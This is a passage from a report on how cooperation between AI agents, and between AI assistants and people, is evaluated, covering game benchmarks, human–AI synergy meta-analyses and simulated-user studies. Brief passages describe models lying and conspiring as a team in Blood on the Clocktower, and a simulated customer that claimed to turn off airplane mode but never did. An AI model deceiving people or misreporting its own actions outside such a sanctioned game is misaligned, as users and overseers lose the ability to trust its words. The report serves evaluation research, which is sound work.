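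Each test in Melting Pot combines a game with a background population, a group of agents that the researchers trained in advance and kept for testing. The 2021 suite has more than 80 combinations, for two to sixteen players. Some of the games are purely competitive, some have shared rewards, and many have mixed motives. Designers can train their agents in a game for as long as they like, but the agents first meet the background population in the test, where they can't train further. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) keeps these rules. It assumes that agents know the game and tests only how they cope with unfamiliar individuals.

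The tests come in three modes. In visitor mode, the tested agents are a minority and must adapt to the others' habits. In resident mode, they are the majority and a few unfamiliar agents join them. In universalisation mode, copies of one agent fill every seat, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

The main score is the average reward of the tested agents,

R̄ = (1/m) Σ E[Rᵢ],

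where m is the number of tested agents, Rᵢ is the total reward of agent i, and the sum leaves out the background players.

One of the games, Clean Up, shows why the modes matter. Players earn rewards by picking berries, but the berries grow poorly if the river gets too dirty, and a player who is cleaning the river isn't picking. Suppose there are eight players, and the background population takes turns cleaning. Compare an agent that only picks with one that takes its turn. With invented but plausible rewards, the scores might be:

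| Mode | Only picks | Takes turns |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor (one tested agent, seven background players) | 100 | 70 |
| Resident (seven tested agents, one background player) | 5 | 68 |
| Universalisation (eight copies) | 0 | 70 |

Visitor mode alone would rank the freeloader first. The main score also ignores how much the freeloader hurts the seven others, whose average reward might fall from 70 to 60. Leibo and colleagues suggest reporting the background players' rewards as a second measure, because those rewards may indicate how an agent would affect people. In a test of cooperation, this measure is as important as the main score.

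The test also picks each tested agent independently from the group that trained together. If training produced four specialist cleaners and four specialist pickers, a test game might include seven pickers. Agents therefore have to work out during the game who does what.

Leibo and colleagues tried several standard training methods, rewarding some agents for their own results and others for the group's. The agents rewarded for the group's results often did worse with unfamiliar partners, possibly because everyone they met in training was also working for the group, so they never had to deal with a freeloader. High group reward in training was therefore a poor predictor of how well agents would cooperate with new partners.

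The researchers want agents to work with unfamiliar individuals "who may well be human", but every stranger in the tests is a trained agent. The background population also limits what a test can reveal. For example, if none of its members cleans the river on a fixed rota, the test can't show whether an agent can follow one.

### Concordia: negotiating with invented characters

The agents in Melting Pot can't talk. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe a contest that moved the same design to language models. Agents acted and spoke in ordinary English, and a "game master" program decided what happened as a result and calculated the scores. There were five kinds of scene:

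- Friends choose a pub. Each has a favourite, they want to end up together, and a pub may close unexpectedly.
- Merchants haggle over the price of fruit.
- Workers decide whether to strike. A strike raises everyone's wages if enough of them join, but a worker who stays on the job gets paid that day.
- Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and the elders have to keep their own villagers on side.
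- Contestants on a reality show discuss strategy and then play a series of small games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

The contest drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted agents. All the agents ran on Gemma 2, a small language model with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote only the program around the model, which could store memories, do calculations and choose its prompts. Using the same model for every agent stopped richer teams from winning with a stronger one, but the results come from a model far weaker than current ones.

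Teams practised on public scenes, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 new ones with different settings and characters. The organisers based the background characters on common patterns in human behaviour, such as naive generosity, stubbornness, and cooperating only if others do. They also included a few scenes with characters who offered no real chance to cooperate, to test whether agents could avoid being exploited.

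To make scenes comparable, Smith and colleagues rescaled each score so that 0 was the lowest possible result and 1 the highest. The average was 0.426. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. The organisers had labelled each scene in advance with the skills they expected it to require. A label for any one of persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion.

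Several participants said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenes. Smith and colleagues list this as a limitation, since the low scores may reflect overfitting to those scenes rather than the limits of language models. But the gap is also a good argument for the design, because a contest held only on the practice scenes would have made the agents look like better cooperators than they were.

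The greater weakness of the Concordia contest is that language models played all the people. An agent that scored well on persuasion had persuaded a language model instructed to behave like a stubborn friend, and the contest provides no evidence on whether a real friend would be harder or easier to persuade. The organisers also had a language model read the logs and rate each agent from 1 to 5 on traits such as fairness and empathy, whereas in the Hanabi trials people who had played with the agents gave the ratings.

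Organisers could check this fairly cheaply by having people play some of the background roles and seeing whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

### How a shared result becomes a win

Most recent game benchmarks for language models produce a ranking. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest, run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a company that hosts AI competitions. The benchmark covers 39 models, ten games and 147,015 matches. Seven of the games, including chess, checkers and poker, are two-player and zero-sum.

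The ten games have different scoring systems, so the researchers reduce each match to a win (1), a draw (0.5) or a loss (0). From these results they calculate the same kind of rating that Jaderberg and colleagues used for Capture the Flag, giving each game equal weight.

The two models' results in a match always add up to 1, so one model can rise in the ranking only if another falls, whatever the original game was like.

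This matters most in Bargaining. Two models divide some books, hats and basketballs, and neither is told how much each item is worth to the other. Each model scores the value of the items it receives, or zero if they don't agree in time. Suppose they find a deal worth 9 points to one and 8 to the other. If the higher score counts as the win, the model with 8 points gets a loss, just as it would with 1 point. If it had refused every offer, both models would have scored zero and drawn. The ranking would thus reward a model for refusing a deal that was good for both sides.

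The models may not play this way, since the game itself gives them points for what they receive. But the ranking can't show which of them tend to find good deals. To show that, the researchers would need to report the two models' combined points as a share of the most they could have earned together.

The Coin Game measures a jointly earned result better. Two teams of two collect coins on separate boards. Each player has a preferred colour, and the team gains points for coins in either member's colour but loses many for coins in any other colour. Teammates can't talk, so each has to work out the other's colour from how the other moves. The teams can't interfere with each other, so the one with more points has done better at a cooperative task.

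However, both members of a team are copies of the same model. The same is true of Word Association, a game based on Codenames in which one player gives a one-word clue and the other guesses which words on the board it refers to. A clue counts as good even if only a copy would understand it. The comparison between teams is sound, but it compares self-play scores.

Even so, the results suggest that an overall ranking is a poor guide to the cooperative games. Gemini 3 Flash Preview came 23rd overall but fifth in the Coin Game, while Claude Opus 5.5 came 11th overall and 28th in the Coin Game. Places vary a lot between games of every kind, not just cooperative ones. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, came first overall but last in Dots and Boxes, a pencil-and-paper game of drawing lines.

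Plomecka and colleagues also asked 15 game researchers and enthusiasts to rate, from 0 to 5, how much each game depends on various skills. For "social/mental-state reasoning", poker averaged 4.07, the Coin Game 4.00 and Word Association 3.89. The definition covers both bluffing and cooperation, so a model can earn a high social score by reading opponents well at poker. Someone choosing an assistant would want separate scores for bluffing and cooperation.

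### Blood on the Clocktower: copies that conspire

Blood on the Clocktower, a party game of secret roles, leaves more room for teamwork. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reports 386 matches of it. The evil players know who their teammates are, but the good players don't know whom to trust. Each night one of the evil players, the Demon, kills a player. Each day everyone votes on whom to execute, and the good team wins if it executes the Demon in time.

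In one match, GPT-6 Astra played the evil team. The Demon pretended to be the Investigator, a good character who learns who may be evil. A teammate, whose power would still help the team after death, privately suggested that the Demon accuse it. The Demon did so, and the other players executed the teammate. A good player then used an ability to confirm that the dead player had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player, and the evil team won.

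This is real coordination under partial information. Two players had to give up something now for a shared advantage later, and the plan depended on what the other players would learn and how they would interpret it. It would be hard to explain as a fixed habit from training.

The results don't isolate this ability. Astra's rating is about 430 points above Claude Opus 4.6's, so it should win about 92% of their matches. It might do so by coordinating better with its allies, lying better to its opponents or spotting lies more often. As in Diplomacy, a win rate combines all three. Each side also consisted of copies of one model, so the teammate that offered to be accused was dealing with a player that reasoned the same way. To measure how much this helped, Patel could replace one evil player with a different model of similar strength and see how far the team's win rate fell.

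### AgentWorld: who contributed to the result?

*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has no opposing team. Its 100 tasks, written by people and set in an online role-playing game, are for teams of 3 to 20 agents with different skills, equipment and starting places. In one task, miners dig ore and coal, a smelter turns them into iron bars, and smiths forge the bars into weapons. In each round, every agent takes one action, such as harvesting, crafting or sending a chat message. Agents can't see what their teammates see or think, so they have to ask. Teams have between 25 and 55 rounds.

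One model controlled all the agents on a team. The table shows how often each of the four main models completed the task and how many messages its teams sent. The last two columns give the average share of actions that contributed to the result.

| Model | Tasks completed | Messages per task | Contributing actions, all tasks | Contributing actions, completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 11.0 | 32.0% | 60.9% |
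| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.0% | 26.6 | 29.4% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.0% | 44.1 | 20.6% | 57.1% |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20.0% | 7.5 | 12.5% | – |

To measure contribution, the researchers start from the action that completed the task and work backwards. In each earlier round, a language model judges which actions made a later contributing action possible. The measure is then

CCE = |C| / |T|,

where C is the set of contributing actions and T is the set of all actions. In one task, for example, a lumberjack cut logs and passed them to a woodworker and a wizard, who needed them for crafting. Of the team's 27 actions, 12 contributed, so the measure was 12/27, or 44.4%.

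Shu and colleagues conclude that less than a third of all actions contributed to success even for the best model, and call this massive inefficiency. But their measure counts a failed task as zero, however useful its actions were, so Gemini's 32% is roughly its success rate multiplied by the 61% of actions that contributed when it succeeded. The 32% is low partly because Gemini's teams often failed. The 61% may be somewhat too high, because the researchers told the judge to count even marginal help.

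The judgements seem reasonably reliable. A person who labelled 84 actions agreed with the language model on 69 of them, and three judge models ranked the four tested models in the same order.

AgentWorld's measure is better at finding wasted effort than cooperation, because a high share of contributing actions doesn't necessarily mean that teammates helped each other. If a task needs ten logs and two agents each cut five without meeting, all their actions contribute. The interdependence measure that Biswas and colleagues used in Overcooked would count none of these actions, because nothing passed from one player to the other.

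In baseline runs with Gemini 3 Flash, teams completed only 22.9% of tasks when chat was switched off. Giving them a plan written by people didn't help (17.6%), apparently because they couldn't check on one another or change the plan when something went wrong. When one agent could read every message and direct the team, the rate rose to 60.0%. Communication clearly mattered, although the table shows that more messages didn't mean more success. When Shu and colleagues sorted Gemini's communication errors, the largest group (38%) was outdated or redundant messages, such as requests for materials to make an item that a teammate had already made.

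A single agent with everybody's skills and items completed 28.6% of tasks. This doesn't prove that the tasks need a team, because some of the team's advantage may have come from taking more actions rather than from coordination. Each agent takes one action per round, so if the lone agent had the same number of rounds, it had far fewer actions than a team of ten.

The success rates are also out of date. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) reports that four copies of a newer model finished the building and survival game Minecraft by defeating its final dragon. With no assigned roles, the agents divided the work themselves, recovered one another's lost items and kept to a plan for more than 27 hours, despite dying 605 times. This was a single run on an easy setting, but it was a much longer joint task than any in AgentWorld.

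These agents coordinated through chat and a shared memory. A person can't read an AI system's memory as fast as a copy can, or add everything they know to it. The result shows how well copies can cooperate when they have a good way to share information, but it gives little idea of how one of them would do with three human players.

### Checking AI partners against people

Few experiments have tested the same programs with both AI partners and people. An early one is *Learning in Repeated Games* (Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues, 2014). Fifty-eight people, nearly all graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, played four simple mixed-motive games, each with a different partner and for at least 50 rounds. The partner could be another person, a learning algorithm called S++, an older learning algorithm or a simple program that copied its partner's moves. The players didn't know which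 kind of partner they had, couldn't talk to their partner, and earned money according to their points.

One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earned 0.6 points if both cooperated and 0.2 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 1 and the other nothing. A player therefore always earns more in the current round by defecting, but two players who keep cooperating earn three times as much as two who keep defecting. S++ chooses among ready-made strategies, some meant to lead the partner and others to follow, and stops using those that look unpromising. The older algorithm learns to predict its partner's next move and picks the best reply, which led two copies of it to settle on defecting.

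Across the four games, pairs of S++ earned more than pairs of people, who often failed to reach a compromise. The older algorithm did worst with its own copies. When paired with a person, S++ earned about as much as another person did, and the older algorithm earned less.

Tests with AI partners alone would therefore have ranked the two algorithms correctly, but misled us about how S++ compared with people, because its lead disappeared when its partner was a person. Two algorithms and four small games are too few to show how often this happens. But the study includes pairs of people as a baseline, which Melting Pot, Concordia and the 2026 benchmarks lack.

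AI partners are most useful for finding out why an agent fails. Researchers can run the same scene a thousand times, switching off the chat or changing one character's habits to see what difference it makes. They can also expose an agent to freeloaders and cheats without paying people to play with them.

Success with unfamiliar AI partners shows only that an agent can adapt to the kinds of partner the designers thought of. People may misunderstand the agent in ways that no AI partner does.

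Researchers who can afford only a small trial with people might use AI partners to decide which agents to include, but this can exclude agents that work well with people. In Hanabi, it could have excluded the rule-based Intentional AI, which scored far below Other-Play with unfamiliar AI partners but nearly matched it with people. Researchers should therefore include a few low-scoring agents in the human trial to see how often the selection is wrong.

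## Language-model assistants working with people: comparing the team with each member alone

A Hanabi player needs a partner, but someone with a maths problem can solve it alone, ask a chatbot for the answer, or work on it with the chatbot. Evaluators can therefore compare the team's score with the score each member gets alone.

### Augmentation and synergy

In the full design, researchers give the same tasks to people alone, to the AI alone, and to people working with the AI. The team shows augmentation if it beats the person alone, and synergy if it beats whichever member does better alone.

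Suppose a person answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly without help and then tries two assistants, making the final decision each time. Assistant A is usually right but gives answers without explanation, so the person can't tell when to trust it. Assistant B makes more mistakes but shows its reasoning, which lets the person catch many of them.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90 | 70 |
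| Right answers the person rejects | 18 | 4 |
| Wrong answers the person corrects | 3 | 14 |
| Team | 75 | 80 |
| Augmentation (team minus person) | +15 | +20 |
| Synergy (team minus better member) | −15 | +10 |

A is the stronger AI on its own, but B makes a better team with the person. If the person has to stay involved, B is the better choice. Otherwise, the best option is to let A work alone, which scores 90.

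Synergy is useful for deciding whether to form a team, but not for ranking assistants, because a team can more easily outscore a poor AI working alone. An AI that scored 50 alone and 65 with this person would have a synergy of +5, even though its team scored lower than A's.

### The average result, before and after chatbots

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that reported scores for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. These experiments gave 370 comparisons. The paper puts them on one scale using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

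Teams beat people working alone by 0.64 on average, but fell 0.23 short of the better member. The second figure may slightly understate how well teams do. When the two members are about equally good, luck decides which one scores higher in a small experiment, and the team is then compared with the luckier score.

Teams fell 0.27 short of the better member when participants chose from a fixed set of options, but were 0.19 ahead when participants created something, such as a text or an image. With only 34 comparisons on creative tasks, that lead could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

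Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. Teams beat both members by 0.46 when the person was stronger, and fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. The AI helped people more with the reviews, by 14 points against 9, but only the bird teams were more accurate than both the person and the AI alone.

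The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so this judgement mattered a great deal, but they may have had little chance to improve it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the same 74 papers and finds that most of the studies lacked features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their answers were right. Studies that gave this feedback showed somewhat more synergy, though the evidence is tentative.

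Most of the AI systems in these experiments were not language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the comparison for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read new experiments and update the averages. Across the 420 papers covered by October 2026, teams beat people alone by 0.53 and fell 0.35 short of the better member. The margins of error overlap with those from 2024, so it isn't clear that the shortfall has grown, but there is no sign that it has gone away.

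This result has two weaknesses. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a score for the AI working alone, so most of the new experiments can't show whether there was synergy. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so it probably contains little about the models of 2026.

The update suggests dividing the work as one way to build better teams. Synergy was higher when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that had assigned separate parts in advance. The researchers describe the newer finding as exploratory, since the experiments with divided work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

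### Turning an exam into a conversation

Developers usually test language models alone, on questions that contain everything the model needs. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested how well such scores predict what people achieve with the same models. It used 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. In the main study, 650 participants answered some questions alone and others with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. They could ask the chatbot whatever they liked and earned a 10-cent bonus for each correct answer.

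Alone, GPT-4o outscored Llama by 25 percentage points. When people worked with the models, the gap shrank to 9 points if they could use the chatbot straight away, and to 5 points if they first had to attempt the question on their own. In mathematics, people did better with GPT-4o than without it, but worse than GPT-4o did alone.

The AI's solo accuracy on a question correlated at about 0.45 with the accuracy of people using it. Chang and colleagues calculate that the correlation would have been around 0.9 if people had just obtained the AI's usual answers. Solo accuracy was therefore a weak predictor of how accurate people would be with the AI, though it ranked the two models correctly.

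Part of the mismatch came from how developers test models. When the researchers made the AI reply with a single letter, as many tests do, its scores differed from the teams' by 21 points on average. When they let it reply freely, the difference fell to 10 points.

The conversations help explain the rest. Users passed on the question almost word for word, got an answer and submitted it in only 34% of them. GPT-4o alone answered some questions correctly all 50 times it was asked, but some users still got them wrong with its help. In 64% of these unsuccessful conversations, GPT-4o never gave the user the right answer. Users had often asked a related question instead, or left out a number that the problem needed.

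An assistant could prevent some of these errors by noticing missing information and asking for it. An exam that supplies the full question can't test this skill. Users also corrected some of the AI's mistakes, especially Llama's, which helps explain why teams using Llama, the weaker model, did nearly as well as teams using GPT-4o.

### Two abilities in the same person

If some people are better than others at working with AI, a team's score depends partly on who is in it. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) estimated this skill separately from the ability to solve problems alone, using data from 667 people who had worked with the two models used in ChatBench.

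Riedl and Weidmann used item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare candidates who answered different questions. It uses right and wrong answers to estimate each question's difficulty and each person's ability. A person is more likely to answer correctly the further their ability exceeds the question's difficulty. Riedl and Weidmann estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI, as well as the strength of each AI model. These separate estimates make it possible to tell whether someone scored well with AI because of easy questions, a strong model, their own knowledge or their skill at collaborating.

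Using two abilities in the statistical model instead of one is justified only if it improves predictions of people's answers. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that it did, by about five times the standard error of the improvement. The paper also reports that the people who gained most on questions the AI could solve tended to gain most on questions it couldn't. This is evidence that good collaborators didn't simply copy the AI, because copying would help only on questions it could solve.

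People who were better at theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows or is thinking, did better when working with AI but not when working alone. Riedl and Weidmann suggest that such people infer what information the AI lacks and adapt what they tell it. This fits the ChatBench conversations that failed because users left something out. Even for the same person, the quality of the AI's answers varied with how much attention that person paid to the AI's perspective.

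According to the 2026 paper, people with no measured theory of mind gained nothing from the AI, but the estimate is so uncertain that they might have gained or lost a fair amount. The study measured theory of mind without trying to improve it, so it can't show that training people in it would help.

On average, GPT-4o raised people's scores by 29 points and Llama raised them by 23. Riedl and Weidmann call this synergy, but they compare the team with the person alone, so in this report's terms it is augmentation.

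Researchers testing assistants should assign people to them at random. If skilled collaborators choose one assistant and beginners choose another, the first assistant will look better than it is.

### When the user has controls that the assistant lacks

Either member can work on the ChatBench questions alone, but in many real tasks each member has information or controls that the other lacks. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests one such task, technical support for mobile phones, and describes it with the same mathematical model used for the two people carrying a sofa.

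Suppose a customer has no mobile data. The assistant can look up the account and switch on roaming, but only the customer can see the phone's status bar or turn off airplane mode, so the assistant has to find out what the customer sees and explain what to do. A language model plays the customer and uses 30 software tools to simulate checking and changing the phone's settings.

To separate cooperation from problem-solving, Barres and colleagues also tested the assistant without the customer, giving it a summary of the problem and control of the phone. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 34% of tasks with a customer, and its success rate was about 18 percentage points higher without one. For another model, o4-mini, the increase was about 25 points. The assistants' poor guidance explains only part of this difference, because the simulated customer also made mistakes. In three of the 50 conversations the researchers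 checked, such a mistake made success impossible.

Models have since improved a lot on this test. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* leaderboard lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%. A model with that score can gain at most 0.7 percentage points by working without the customer, so the gap from 2025 has nearly closed for the best models.

Some capable models still do much worse. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports 98% for GLM-5.2 on the phone tasks but 67% for Kimi K3. The gap could have a technical cause unrelated to guiding customers.

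Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* adds harder tasks in response. In a new banking test, the assistant has to search 698 documents. The best model at launch succeeded in about 25% of tasks, and in 40% when it was given the right documents. The difficulty is therefore mostly in understanding and applying the bank's rules, which an assistant would have to do even without a customer.

The new voice test is more relevant to cooperation because the simulated caller interrupts and speaks over background noise. Voice assistants completed 31% to 51% of tasks with clear audio and no interruptions, and 26% to 38% under realistic conditions. Many failures began when the assistant misheard a name or an email address, so better speech recognition might solve much of the problem.

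*Collaborative Gym* (2024) tests more open-ended work: planning a trip, analysing a table of data, and writing a paper's related-work section. Neither side has to wait for its turn, so the user can interrupt with a new request while the assistant is still searching, and the assistant can ask a question without stopping work. Real users preferred the results of the best collaborative assistants to those of assistants that worked alone in 86% of comparisons for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for related-work sections.

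Collaboration helped most with travel plans, perhaps because a traveller knows things that the assistant can't look up, such as how early they are willing to get up. These comparisons show that the team beat the AI alone, but not whether it beat the person alone, so they can't establish synergy.

### Simulated users are too easy to help

Most tests of this kind use a language model to play the user. As with the human proxies in Hanabi, this raises the question of whether the simulated user behaves like a real person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people. Both groups brought the same set of 165 airline and shopping requests to the same assistant, which ran on GPT-5.2.

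The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulated users, succeeding in 77.8% of tasks with the easiest one. Simulated users tended to give all the relevant details at once and rarely complained. People wrote short messages in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o playing the user. They were polite in 15% of their turns, compared with 49% for GPT-4o.

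More capable models didn't reliably simulate users more realistically. When Zhou and colleagues told one model how people differ from simulated users, some of its behavior became more humanlike, but it resembled people less overall.

The success rates may be misleading. The benchmark checks whether the company's database ends up in exactly the expected state. People judged 71% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of the gap between real and simulated users may therefore come from the check rather than the assistant's performance.

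Simulated users also represent some people better than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do 18 shopping tasks with an assistant running on GPT-4o. Among Americans, the assistant succeeded 51% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among Americans aged 55 and over, the rates were 52% and 33%. The simulated users predicted results best for speakers of Standard American English, so a test that relied on them would have missed much of this difference.

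The same study found that simulated users made the hardest tasks look too hard and moderately difficult ones too easy. Americans succeeded in 31% of the tasks in which the simulated user had failed all five times. Part of this is a statistical effect, because a task with a true success rate of 20% will produce five failures in a row about a third of the time. Some tasks in the hardest group were therefore probably there by chance.

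### Do simulated users rank assistants correctly?

A simulated user that raises every assistant's score by 14 points would still be useful for choosing between them. *Rufus-Air* (2026) tested four models with three simulated users. Changing the simulated user moved one model's score by 23.7 points, but the ranking of the models changed much less, and in the phone tasks it didn't change at all. This agreement among simulated users is encouraging, but the ranking could still be different with real people.

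*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated users with people. In 909 conversations, people worked on maths problems or documents with nine assistants, and then rated the assistants. A basic simulated user's ratings had a rank correlation with people's ratings of 0.61 in maths and 0.55 in writing. For simulated users that imitated a particular person's knowledge and style, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.70.

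These figures may overstate how well the method ranks assistants. Dou and colleagues split each assistant's maths results by difficulty and its writing results by type of document. If everyone gives lower ratings on hard problems, the correlation rises even if the method ranks the assistants in the wrong order. The profiles also came from the same conversations that the simulated users were imitating.

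*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) offers a more direct test. It compares simulated users' rankings of nine assistants with a ranking derived from real users' satisfaction. The measure is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The best simulated user scored 0.67, matching the real users' ranking on 30 of the 36 pairs. A simulated user running on Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.44, matching on 26 pairs, even though it had the best overall score for realism and ranking combined.

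The assistant's success rate won't reveal a faulty simulated user either. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), an assistant solved 94.7% of phone tasks with each of two simulated users, although one played its part much better than the other. In one successful conversation, the simulated customer said it was turning off airplane mode but never did.

Another possible problem is that an assistant learns the habits of the one simulated user it trains with, much as self-play agents learn the habits of their copies. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) looked at two assistants trained with different simulated users. At first, each had an advantage with its own training partner. The researchers don't treat this as a stable effect, because the advantage disappeared after twice as much training and they trained each assistant only once.

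### Will better models make these tests unnecessary?

A sufficiently capable assistant might cooperate well without being tested for cooperation specifically, since asking good questions and explaining things clearly also take intelligence. The phone-support results support this, since models went from failing most of the tasks to solving nearly all of them within about a year. Teams with GPT-4o also outscored teams with Llama in both studies that compared the two models.

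However, the customers in the phone tasks were simulated, and the studies of shopping and airline tasks suggest that real customers are harder to help. In ChatBench, most of GPT-4o's solo advantage disappeared once people were involved. Similarly, teams in the pooled experiments fell furthest behind their better member when that member was the AI.

Another version of the objection is that, given these losses, the person should be left out and the team need not be tested. This is a good argument for multiple-choice questions if the AI scores 90 alone and 75 with help. It doesn't work when the person has to operate the phone or is the only one who knows what they want from a holiday. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their analysis excluded tasks that neither side could do alone, so its negative average doesn't cover such tasks.

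People can also contribute knowledge when the AI is capable of doing the task alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that combining diagnoses from doctors and AI systems gave more accurate results than using either group alone, because the two groups made different mistakes. The study used more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. It shows that the doctors contributed something, but not that a doctor and an AI would do as well by talking to each other.

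Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that the field should move from measuring what AI does on its own to evaluating it together with people. Stronger models make it easier to identify where a team's mistakes come from. If an AI answers every question correctly alone, a team can't outperform it, but each mistake the team makes must come from the conversation or the person's final decision. Researchers could repeat ChatBench with a 2026 model that gets nearly every question right and measure how many points lower people score with the model than it scores alone.
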